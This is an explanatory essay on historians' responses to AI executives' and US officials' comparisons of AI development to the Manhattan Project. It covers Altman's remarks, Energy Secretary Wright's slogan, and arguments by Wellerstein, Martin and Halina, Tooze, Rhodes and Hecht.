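# What historians say about AI executives' comparisons of their work to the Manhattan Project

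## What did AI executives compare to the Manhattan Project, and who has answered them?

The Manhattan Project was the secret US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, with British and Canadian help. Heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have likened their work to it for about a decade. The best-known examples come from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The US Department of Energy also took up the phrase in 2025. Nuclear historians have answered in essays and interviews, and so have writers on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. They disagree about how much of the comparison to accept.

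Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Gibbons judges that the nuclear analogy has prevailed over all of them.

### The project in outline

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, a sign that uranium nuclei had split. Physicists soon named this process fission. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might turn the discovery into a bomb. Roosevelt first appointed a small advisory committee, and the Manhattan Project began only in 1942, when the Army took over. Popular accounts often omit these intermediate steps. Posner (2026), in *Are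 AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project".

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from that September, put most of its roughly $2 billion into factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee made enriched uranium and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs, was small by comparison. Richard Rhodes, author of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the average age there was 27, which made Oppenheimer, at 39, old for the lab.

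Germany surrendered in May 1945, before a bomb was ready. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The laboratories eventually passed to the Department of Energy, founded in 1977.

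In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) describes how the project went from "literally table-top science in 1939" to a full weapons production system by late summer 1945, which he considers nearly miraculous. People who ask for another Manhattan Project usually have that speed in mind, and think less often of the bombing of Hiroshima.

### What Altman said

Altman used the phrase before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran, should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could get many of the top fifty or so people in the field to join, and he wanted the technology to belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". OpenAI began as a non-profit that December.

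The remark that critics quote comes from a 2019 interview that Altman gave to Cade Metz of the New York Times. Metz (2023) published it in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Altman called the American effort to build the bomb a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". The wording is odd because it measures the Manhattan Project against OpenAI rather than the reverse, and "aspire" leaves open how far Altman thought the company had got. But he was plainly comparing size and ambition, and the sentence doesn't liken AI to a bomb.

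That distinction was soon lost. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) quoted the passage accurately, but its headline presented it as a remark about weapons. In Alta the same year, Jennet Conant, a historian of Los Alamos, wrote that Altman had called the wartime effort a project on the scale of GPT-4. He cannot have meant that, because he made the remark in 2019, before GPT-4 existed. The error doesn't undermine Conant's wider argument about Altman, but anyone who quotes the remark from her essay will think he was boasting about a product, when he was talking about an organisation.

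In the same conversation with Metz, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible."

Altman returned to the subject on 23 July 2025, this time talking about the bomb. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend (*#599*, 2025), he spoke of moments when scientists look at their creation and ask "what have we done?" His "most iconic example" was the Manhattan Project scientists at the Trinity test, watching a "not human scale kind of power" that everyone knew would reshape the world. He said people working on AI "have that feeling in a very deep way".

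Almost at once, Altman offered "maybe a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb", the transistor, which is the switch inside every computer and phone. He was talking about the transistor when he said "that's what AI is going to be like". The two precedents are very different, because governments built the bomb and kept it, while companies put the transistor into so many products that, as Altman remarked, people stopped thinking about it. Press reports oversimplified the passage. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* quoted the transistor line first and the Trinity line afterwards, which hid the fact that he had moved to a milder comparison. Its headline also said he was comparing OpenAI, when he had spoken of a feeling among AI researchers generally.

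### How the phrase became official

People in Washington had begun to use the comparison by 2024. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, as Gibbons recounts. Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, was three weeks into the job when he made the comparison to reporters outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. Laskey's report for the local paper, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, records this early use of the phrase.

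Later that week, on 28 February 2025, Wright repeated the comparison at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, he called it "Manhattan Project 2" at the news conference and said it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* uses the same phrase but describes Wright as calling for such a project, whereas in the radio quotation he announces that it has begun.

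OpenAI co-hosted that day's event, at which more than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models. Its president, Greg Brockman, stood beside Wright and contributed a statement to the department's press release about working closely with the US government. The statement did not mention the Manhattan Project, so the release is evidence of what Wright thought, but only of OpenAI's willingness to appear with him.

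Wright repeated the comparison later in 2025, writing on X that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project," as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported. On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is supposed to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In announcing it, the Department of Energy (2025) quoted Wright on the "brightest minds and industries" that had answered the nation's call from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo missions. Wright was now using the comparison to talk about winning a race, whereas Altman had used it to describe the scale he aspired to.

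### Three comparisons under one name

People arguing about "the Manhattan Project comparison" are often disputing different claims, and evidence that would settle one has little bearing on the others.

Some comparisons are about organisation, where people liken an AI company or effort to the Manhattan Project in scale, ambition or method. Altman's 2015 email and 2019 remark are examples, as is most of what Wright said. These comparisons can be tested by looking at budgets, staff, secrecy and how clear the goal was.

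To compare the technologies is to say that AI resembles the atomic bomb in power or danger. Altman's talk of Trinity comes close to this. In 2023 he had also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone could agree with that statement without thinking that OpenAI resembles Los Alamos.

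Most comparisons of AI leaders to Oppenheimer come from journalists and critics. New York Magazine made the comparison in the title of a 2023 profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. In the more hostile *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines Oppenheimer as the head of a private weapons company who lets President Truman have the bomb only on conditions. His target is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the US government over military use of its models. Torenberg says that Amodei thinks AI is like a nuclear weapon, but does not quote him saying so.

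In *AI vs The Bomb*, the philosopher Don Howard quotes the 2019 remark and reasons that if OpenAI is like the Manhattan Project, then Altman is like Oppenheimer, a comparison he calls "preposterous". Altman's quoted words about scale do not commit him to comparing himself to Oppenheimer. The line he borrowed from Oppenheimer gives Howard's inference a little more support, but quoting Oppenheimer is far from claiming a similar place in history.

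Some replies are less opposed than they look, because they address different claims. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compared Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to Szilard, and the engineers who can make AI chips run efficiently to the bomb project's scarce specialists. Rhodes took up neither comparison and answered that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", which is a comparison of technology. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, reject the comparison of organisation nearly point by point, but they allow that AI might well bring widespread change. Rhodes could therefore be right about the technology and Martin and Halina about the organisation.

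### Who has answered

Four of the respondents work on the history of nuclear science and weapons. Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology, wrote a book on American nuclear secrecy. Rhodes came to the subject as a journalist, and his history of the bomb won a Pulitzer Prize. Joseph Martin is a historian of physics; his co-author Marta Halina is a philosopher of science who studies animal and artificial minds. David Hecht teaches a course called "The Nuclear Age" at Bowdoin College in Maine, and gave his views to its student newspaper, The Bowdoin Orient, in *Reflections on science history* (2026).

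Hecht is also one of the writers on Oppenheimer, with a book on his public image. Conant wrote *109 East Palace*, a history of wartime Los Alamos. Her grandfather, the Harvard president James B. Conant, was a senior scientific adviser to the project and later opposed the hydrogen bomb alongside Oppenheimer. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin wrote *American Prometheus*, the biography behind Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*. The sociologist Charles Thorpe wrote *Oppenheimer: The Tragic Intellect*. When the film came out, Thorpe (2023) asked why American culture dwells on the man more than on the horror of Hiroshima. That question is awkward for any comparison of a person to Oppenheimer, although Thorpe appears not to have applied it to AI executives himself.

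Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, does not appear to have responded to the AI executives' comparison. He would be well placed to compare a wartime state programme with a private investment boom, because he wrote a standard history of the Nazi war economy and comments widely on current finance.

Several of the sharpest replies come from people who are not historians. Gibbons is a political scientist who studies nuclear arms control. Howard, at the University of Notre Dame, works close to the field as a long-time editor of Einstein's papers. Michael Posner writes on business and human rights. Torenberg works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has a professional interest in how Washington treats AI companies. Eric Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, falls between the historians and the others. In his Common Dreams article *No, We Don’t Need a New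 Manhattan Project for AI*, he answered a social media post by the Energy Department and called the original project a warning and "no blueprint".

Nobody seems to have surveyed historians about these comparisons. The evidence comes from a few individuals who felt strongly enough to write about the subject or were asked about it in interviews, so counting those for and against would reveal little about the profession as a whole.

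Few of these writers were answering an AI executive. Wellerstein's essay predates OpenAI by two years and deals with calls for a new Manhattan Project in any field, from cancer to solar power. Martin and Halina published theirs in August 2019, before Altman's remark became public. They had in mind Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a former official of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, and common descriptions of the AI company DeepMind. Rhodes was responding to Patel, and Hecht to a former student's questions. Conant and Howard challenge Altman by name, and Ross challenges the government.

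Martin and Halina wrote three years before ChatGPT, and Conant, Howard and Rhodes in the months after GPT-4, so their assumptions about AI, unlike their account of 1945, need checking against the systems of late 2026. Hecht and Gibbons both commented in 2026 and had much more recent AI in mind.

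## Why do historians distrust calls for "a new Manhattan Project"?

Historians objected to the phrase before AI executives took it up. Wellerstein argued against it at length on 14 November 2013, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that veterans of the bomb project helped to found after the war. His essay doesn't mention AI, so anyone who cites it against Altman or Wright is extending his argument.

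### A phrase for every cause

Using Google's alerts for new web pages, Wellerstein found that someone called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week. People wanted one for cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, thorium reactors, global warming, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements, and protecting the island of Manhattan from the rising sea.

To find out how old the habit was, he used the Google Ngram Viewer, which charts how common a phrase is in the books Google has scanned. He searched American English for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". A search for the name alone would have turned up histories of the bomb. He points out that even "a Manhattan Project" catches phrases like "a Manhattan Project veteran", though the trend was similar. His two phrases were rare during the Cold War and started to become more common only after the Soviet Union fell.

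The graph shows relative frequency in print, not what the writers meant, and Wellerstein doesn't explain the timing. He bases his main criticism more on the list of causes, which have little in common except that their advocates want a lot of money spent on them. He writes that the Manhattan Project ought to mean more than "a big government investment".

Energy Secretary Wright's version is similarly loose. *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*, a newsletter from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History in Albuquerque, describes his slogan as covering both American dominance in AI and a revival of nuclear power.

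### What a real repeat would involve

Wellerstein then asks what people would be calling for if they meant it. He first points out that a public call for a Manhattan Project is contradictory, because the original was secret and nobody called for it publicly. Einstein and Szilard lobbied Roosevelt in private, and anyone who had campaigned openly during the war "would have been rudely silenced" by the project's security staff.

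The secrecy also kept Congress out. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, told the president in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous", so the early money came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Bush guessed the bomb would cost $400 million, and it cost five times that. At its peak, in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

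The Manhattan Project's purpose changed during the war. American officials began the work because they feared a German bomb and wanted a deterrent. As the money and effort mounted, they came to assume that the United States would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Hardly anyone had thought through what would come afterwards, and Wellerstein blames this for the fact that the United States had no coherent policy on atomic energy, domestic or international, when the war ended.

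He also points out that the project was largely an industrial effort, not a triumph of pure science. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium, took about 80% of the money. People who call for a new Manhattan Project while imagining brilliant physicists in the desert are thinking of Los Alamos, which took about 4%.

Wellerstein still does not rule out a repeat. He would accept one if the country faced an existential threat comparable to "the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb". That fear was mistaken, since Germany, as he notes, never committed the people or resources for a real production programme. A mistaken threat can therefore meet his condition, which makes it easier to meet than it looks. Wright, who thinks it critical that the United States win the AI race, could say that he meets it. So could someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, though that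 person would probably want the money spent on preventing it. Both would still have to argue for the threat before using the name, which the advocate of nutritional supplements would find hard to do.

Wellerstein considers alternatives for people who only want a national success to point to. Many critics at the time saw the Apollo programme as extravagant Cold War propaganda, but its worst features were far milder than the deaths of many tens of thousands of people. In the Human Genome Project, government laboratories, universities and companies worked together, yielding few immediate products but many new tools. That seems much closer than building a bomb to the Genesis Mission's stated aim of making scientists more productive.

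Wellerstein's latest book is about President Truman and the bomb, and he appears not to have commented at any length on the AI comparison. In a May interview for the American Institute of Physics's *Q&A* (2026), he discussed how to write nuclear history, and AI did not come up. He said he cares less about whether the bombings were "necessary" than about how people came to frame the question that way. In his 2013 essay, he takes a similar approach to the phrase "a new Manhattan Project".

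### Borrowed authority

Martin and Halina applied the complaint to AI in a 2019 essay for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily. Durham University keeps the manuscript in its repository. Most of the essay lists differences between AI and the bomb project, but it opens with two reasons why a poor comparison does harm.

Historians distrust these calls partly because people who invoke a famous project "aim to borrow the authority" of its success. When a speaker says that AI matters as much as the bomb did, listeners remember that the bomb project worked and conclude that the country should pay whatever AI costs, although nobody has argued for that. Martin and Halina write that the comparison implies "we should not bat an eye at ploughing limitless resources" into AI.

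The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission is a good example of these calls. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* quotes the White House as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which had been "instrumental to our victory in World War II". The remark about victory is there for prestige, since it contains no information about AI. Vox describes the mission as a $320 million initiative, while Martin and Halina put the cost of the original at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, so the announced sum is roughly 1% of that. More money may follow, and the order compared urgency and ambition rather than budgets, but budgets are easier to check.

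Invoking the Manhattan Project can also help companies fend off regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that talk of an AI arms race makes any restraint on the large technology companies look "plainly unpatriotic", as if someone were trying to block Apollo or the Manhattan Project. This is a critic's account of how the industry argues, but a legislator who proposes a delay starts at a disadvantage if officials say the country is in a second Manhattan Project and has to win.

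Critics disagree about what is wrong with AI developers borrowing the Manhattan Project's prestige. In a July 2023 newspaper opinion piece, *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, Theodore Kim and Shelly Lesher contrast nuclear scientists moved by duty and patriotism with an AI industry moved by greed. They think AI developers don't deserve the project's good name, which they want to protect. Wellerstein questions that good name, since he thinks the project was a troubling model even for its own time. Martin and Halina raise both kinds of objection. After listing differences between the two efforts, they add that the project was a straightforward success only by the standard of "gadget production", and that its scientists foresaw many of the problems the bomb would cause but found no effective response.

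An AI company can borrow authority from the Manhattan Project only if its audience admires the project. Someone who thinks mainly of the people killed at Hiroshima will not trust the company more for making the comparison. Altman seems to prefer the admiring view. According to Vox, he was disappointed that the film *Oppenheimer* wasn't one that "would inspire a generation of kids to be physicists".

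Martin and Halina's other reason is that analogies "constrain our thinking". People who have the bomb project in mind ask who will get there first and how much to spend. They also tend to split into utopians and pessimists, and the two camps crowd out discussion of the smaller ways AI might change existing institutions. Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid as an analogy, though they concede that it lacks "a certain flair". The grid grew piecemeal, while people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work at large scale.

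Their alternative narrows the discussion too. Someone who pictures a grid will ask about access, prices and regulators, but probably not about whether the technology could kill a great many people. In 2019 that may have seemed a small loss. In August 2026, experts in Silicon Valley told the historian Timothy Garton Ash to expect an extraordinary takeoff within a couple of years, as AI systems began to train their own successors. His *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) treats human extinction as a possibility that serious people discuss. The warning that an analogy can narrow the questions people ask holds up well against such predictions, but the preference for a mundane comparison depended a good deal on what AI could do in 2019. Using several analogies seems safer if each one hides something.

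### The comfort of a known ending

On 2 October 2026, Tooze argued in the Financial Times that the AI race is not a re-run of the Manhattan Project. The next day, he published *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) in issue 477 of his newsletter Chartbook, objecting that historical comparisons of this kind are too comforting. He was responding more to the White House and to public debate in general than to any AI executive.

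Tooze argues that people facing uncertainty turn to historical stories that end well. Those who see a new fascism know that the old one lost, and those who see a new nuclear arms race know that governments managed the last one and that the West "won the Cold War". He believes these happy endings are much more comforting because they go unstated, and he asks whether people would invoke the stories so lightly if they had "truly nightmarish conclusions".

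Speakers have to leave things out to keep the ending happy. They talk about fascism but less about the Holocaust, or about the Manhattan Project but less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Tooze says "barely appear" in Nolan's film. He makes the same point about the government in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'"), which appears to be a Chinese translation of the Financial Times column. He writes that the White House links the Genesis Mission to the bomb project to create urgency and drama while also reassuring people, and that the result is a cleaned-up picture of the present danger.

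This complaint is separate from the one about borrowed authority. Even if an AI programme fully deserved the Manhattan Project's prestige, Tooze could still object that the comparison had made its audience too relaxed.

His argument would also explain the timing in Wellerstein's graph. Calls for new Manhattan Projects became common after the Cold War, when writers knew that the arms race had ended without a nuclear war. During the arms race, the name may have been too frightening to attach to a programme for solar power. The fit is only suggestive, because a fashion among speechwriters would produce the same curve.

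Tooze's argument has a weak point, however, because it runs together the wartime project and the Cold War arms race that followed, and most of the comfort comes from the arms race. The scientists at Los Alamos in the summer of 1945 did not know how things would turn out. A speaker who compares AI researchers to them may be recalling that uncertainty, as Altman was when he told Theo Von about scientists asking "what have we done?" That remark is not soothing, but Altman was describing the Trinity test, three weeks before Hiroshima, and the bombing of a city would have been a much less comfortable example.

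Tooze grants that consoling stories may rally allies to a fight they might win, but he thinks people who tell them will underestimate the danger and, above all, how new their situation is. He thinks it is new chiefly because of the private money behind AI.

### When people mean only scale, or mean a warning

People who use the phrase can reply that they mean only the size or organisation of the effort. Altman's 2015 email to Musk was about gathering the best people in a field. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that it was a mistake to characterise AI as a weapon or frame its development as an arms race. He wanted to keep only the Manhattan Project's method of giving scientists from many disciplines "a goal to really go after".

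Even a fierce critic can use the name "Manhattan Project" to mean only a large, concentrated effort. Eric Ross rejects a new Manhattan Project for AI in the headline of his Common Dreams article, but he endorses a different one to dismantle existing nuclear weapons. He takes the idea from Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and calls it the only "morally defensible Manhattan Project worth pursuing".

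Wellerstein anticipated this defence. He grants that nobody who invokes the project has its whole troubled history in mind, and he takes that as a reason to stop invoking it. His argument is rather weak against Lang, who says which part of the history he is using and which parts he rejects, so a listener can hold him to those limits. It is much stronger against Wright's slogan, which sets no limits and evokes the wartime drama whether or not it applies.

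The strength of the complaint about borrowed authority depends on what the speaker wants from the public. A private email about recruitment asked the public for nothing, but an executive order that asks the country for "a historic national effort" uses the prestige of 1945 in place of an argument. Tooze's complaint applies most strongly to people who say they are comparing only scale, because that comparison leaves out the bombing.

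Garton Ash and Michael Klare use the comparison as a warning, and Tooze can hardly accuse either of forgetting the victims. Garton Ash put Hiroshima in his title, and Klare, who writes on war and security for The Nation, names both Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Klare uses the term "Oppenheimer moment" for a decision to press ahead with a dangerous technology. Klare (2025) recalls that the leaders of Los Alamos sped up their work after Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for it. His account has no happy ending, since he says that the resulting arms race "persists to this day".

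The worry about narrowed thinking applies to these writers too. Martin and Halina complained of dystopian visions as well as utopian ones, and a reader who is waiting for an AI Hiroshima may overlook harms that arrive gradually. When the head of an AI company warns the public by comparing its product to the atomic bomb, investors also take the comparison as a sign that the product is powerful.

Gibbons, who thinks nuclear analogies have mostly led AI policy astray, finds one use for them that avoids most of these objections. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. She compares the two to question whether any one person should have that much power, so the comparison doesn't glorify the executives. She also acknowledges that a nuclear strike could kill huge numbers of people in half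 an hour, whereas the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it.

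## Which historians find the comparison useful, and on what grounds?

Rhodes and Hecht both see a real likeness between AI and the bomb. Niall Ferguson does too in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution that calls for arms control on AI. They accept mostly the comparison between the technologies. None of them argues that an AI company works the way the Manhattan Project did, and Ferguson thinks the leading companies behave more like the Mafia.

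### The bomb as a lesson in unintended consequences

Rhodes learned only in May 2023 that AI researchers prized his history of the bomb, when Patel told him in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* that it was a "cult classic in AI" and that people in the field had recommended it. Patel said these researchers saw their own situation in its early chapters, where a few physicists get the first hints that the atom could release enormous energy. They had noticed that their models reason better as they get larger, and had extrapolated that trend to something like human intelligence, so in their minds they had reached about page 400 of the book.

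Rhodes discussed the bomb's unintended consequences. Each country that worked on it hoped for a weapon that would surpass every other and "aggrandize national power". Instead, the bomb limited that power, since a state that goes to all-out war with a nuclear-armed rival risks its own destruction. By Rhodes's figures, about 15 million people died in 1943 from the war and the Holocaust, but deaths from war then fell to one or two million a year and stayed there, far fewer than die from smoking.

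He ranked AI at least level with the bomb, and shortly afterwards said that people "have no idea what's coming". He wanted laws for AI, and thought that laws had achieved some success with nuclear weapons.

Energy Secretary Wright wants to win the AI race. Governments could learn from Rhodes's account that a country can win such a race and then find that the prize restricts what it can do. Rhodes didn't say what the equivalent for AI would be, and he could hardly have done so, because his point is that the governments building the bomb did not foresee the result.

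Some physicists did foresee deterrence, though. Earlier in the interview, Rhodes described a report that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee scientists in Britain, wrote in 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed. They could think of no structure that would protect anyone from an atomic bomb, and concluded that the only defence was to have one too and threaten to retaliate with it. Rhodes himself pointed out that this is deterrence. So governments failed to anticipate an effect that two of the first people to work out how much uranium a bomb needed had already described. If AI follows the same pattern, somebody may already have described its most important effect without persuading the people in charge.

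Historians also disagree about how far the bomb limited war. Later in 2023 the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, suggested that the horrors of conventional bombing might have been enough to deter the great powers. Rhodes acknowledged that some historians reject the idea of a nuclear peace, but he could see no other explanation for the fall in deaths. He also counted some 13 occasions in the Cold War when luck, or an officer willing to risk a career, averted a nuclear exchange. He thought some leaders had learned to use the bomb to their advantage. India and Pakistan came close to a nuclear exchange in 1999 after deciding that their arsenals made a conventional war safe, and President Putin was relying on Russia's weapons to stop others from interfering in his war. Anyone who applies the example of the bomb to AI should also take the near misses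 into account.

### From the bomb to comic books and coal

Walker then asked Rhodes where the analogy between the bomb and AI holds and where it fails. Rhodes hardly mentioned the bomb in his answer. He compared the alarm over AI to the moral panics that greeted novels, films, comic books, television and video games, a likeness he found "pretty obvious", and he expected this one to settle down too. His more serious worry was that people would lose the ability to tell lies from truth. He had "no idea" what would happen then, and he found no guide to it in nuclear history.

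He was also sarcastic about AI's inventors for asking senators for regulation. In his version, they begged for laws and then added, "don't make me shut down. I'm getting rich here." His point was that new inventions attract bureaucracies, but the joke depends on a profit motive that the scientists at Los Alamos didn't have.

By 2026 Rhodes had moved further from the view that AI researchers take from his book. In The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author*, which describes a visit to him that summer, he said he had watched the AI boom with a sense of déjà vu, since every new technology brings a fear that it will destroy the world. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal "the devil's excrement", and people protested against the car. In time, he said of new technology, "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls". Anthropic's Dario Amodei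 counts Rhodes's book among his favourites and identifies with Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under control. Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak in late 2025, but he had never met Amodei.

This doesn't contradict what Rhodes said in 2023. A technology can transform the world and still come under control, and he had already told Patel that AI needed laws. But his emphasis has changed a great deal, and his examples are odd choices for reassurance. The preachers were wrong about the devil, but coal did lasting harm to the climate, and Rhodes had told Walker that the world urgently needs energy sources that don't produce carbon. Society had centuries to learn to live with coal, but by his own count of the near misses, it had to rely on luck while learning to live with the bomb. His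 reassurance depends on people having as much time to adapt to AI as they had with coal, which he did not try to show.

Amodei is more pessimistic and puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Executives who cite *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to convey how dangerous AI is can claim support from the history it recounts and from some of its author's 2023 remarks, but not from his more recent ones.

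### Builders who saw the danger from the start

Hecht has a more specific reason for taking the comparison seriously. When The Bowdoin Orient asked him in May 2026 how AI resembled the atomic bomb, he first thought of New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg's remark that the creators of both "saw its destructive potential from the start" and pressed on because they were desperate to beat their competitors. Hecht agreed with Goldberg that people can easily exaggerate the doom a new technology will bring, but he thought such early awareness was unusual because the risks of an innovation very often become obvious only over time.

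There is good evidence that both the physicists and the AI executives foresaw the dangers of their work. Frisch and Peierls described the bomb's destructiveness in 1940. Szilard had already foreseen that a chain reaction might lead to energy and, in words that Ferguson quotes, "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". For the AI executives, the evidence is Amodei's odds and the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) had recommended the bomb as a case study for similar reasons: teams in many countries knew beforehand that it might have tremendous implications, and tried to build it anyway. He thought their history could help people working on AI, synthetic biology or nanotechnology, whose future is hard to predict.

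Only a few other technologies share this history. Leading molecular biologists also saw a danger early, and in 1974 they paused some experiments in combining genes and publicly asked their colleagues to do the same until they understood the risks. Early foresight therefore doesn't explain why the builders of the bomb and of AI carried on. Competitive pressure explains more, and Goldberg included it in her remark.

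The two groups also foresaw different kinds of danger. Frisch and Peierls were writing about a weapon, so its destructiveness was the reason for building it. Amodei warns that AI might be destructive despite its makers' intentions or in the hands of people who misuse it. His position is closer to that of the project scientists who worried about a postwar arms race, as some did in the Franck Report of June 1945, because they too were predicting a harm that nobody had set out to cause.

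### Whether a technology has to happen

Hecht doesn't think the likeness means AI must follow the bomb's course. He said choices drive the social changes that people often feel come from the nature of a new technology. Companies and institutions are rushing ahead with AI because none of them wants to be left behind, and "nothing inherent in the technology compels that". He blames incentives and cultural norms.

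His illustration comes from Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, a history of household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have reduced housework, but Cowan argued that they increased it. Families themselves raised their standards of cleanliness. The machines also replaced work that men, children and servants had done, so women did a growing share of what remained.

This contradicts Altman's borrowed line that technology happens because it is possible. It also seems to conflict with Rhodes's remark to Patel that the bomb was "essentially inevitable" even without the Second World War. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Rhodes's book for the reasons physicists kept working on something they thought could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. He concluded that people will almost certainly build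 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if it is technically feasible.

Rhodes and Hecht disagree less than it seems. Rhodes based his claim on the behaviour of states. Once the news of fission spread, every country with the industry to attempt a bomb began to think about one, and the first to build it might dominate the rest. Hecht could accept this argument from incentives, but they would disagree about whether anyone can change those incentives. Rhodes also said that the bomb would probably have come more slowly without the war, so even he leaves some room for choice over the pace. Pace may matter a lot with AI, since the controls he expects society to develop would take time.

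Although Hecht spent most of the interview tracing precedents for AI, he acknowledged another limit on the comparison, saying that "there does seem to be something novel" about AI. His gut feeling was that people's fears come more from AI itself than from memories of earlier technologies. He suggested asking why society has this technology, who benefits from it and what needs it meets. He took the idea from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who argued that a "robotic moment" arrives when people are ready for robots, whether or not the robots are ready for them. The atomic bomb was developed in secret during the war and did not depend on the public being ready for it.

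### What happens when scientists frighten the public

Hecht draws his most practical lesson from an article he teaches by Megan Barnhart Sethi, about scientists who campaigned after the war to put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. They warned the public and policymakers that nuclear weapons were too dangerous to leave to individual nations. People believed them about the danger, but most Americans concluded that the United States should therefore have the weapons, and more of them than any other country.

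People who fear the same danger can still disagree about the remedy. The scientists meant their warning as an argument for sharing control, but someone who distrusted the Soviet Union could take the same facts as an argument for superiority. Hecht therefore doubts that anyone can halt AI "simply by eloquently and urgently articulating its risks".

Ferguson gives a recent example of this reaction, though he doesn't connect it with Sethi's history. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the "ultimate threat" from AI as someone using biological data to stumble on something ten times worse than Covid. He concluded, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." An AI executive who warns of catastrophe and also talks of competition with China gives officials both parts of that argument.

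But the American public of 2026 has not reacted as the public Sethi describes did. In a poll that Ferguson cites, two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76% thought it needed regulation. Almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more regulation. People who fear AI seem to want less of it or tighter rules, and local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of data centres. One reason may be that AI is already in their schools and workplaces and its data centres are near their homes, whereas few Americans in 1946 had any daily contact with the bomb. Bessent's reaction fits Hecht's lesson much better than the public's does.

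Hecht also modified the lesson when The Bowdoin Orient asked what had worked better than fear. He named the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1972 American ban on the pesticide DDT, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He granted that all three came about partly because the public and policymakers knew of a danger, but he objects to relying on fear as the main strategy. In each case, the campaigners also won over their opponents. Governments accepted the test ban once scientists and policymakers were satisfied that they could test underground instead, and the DDT ban had to wait for safer alternatives.

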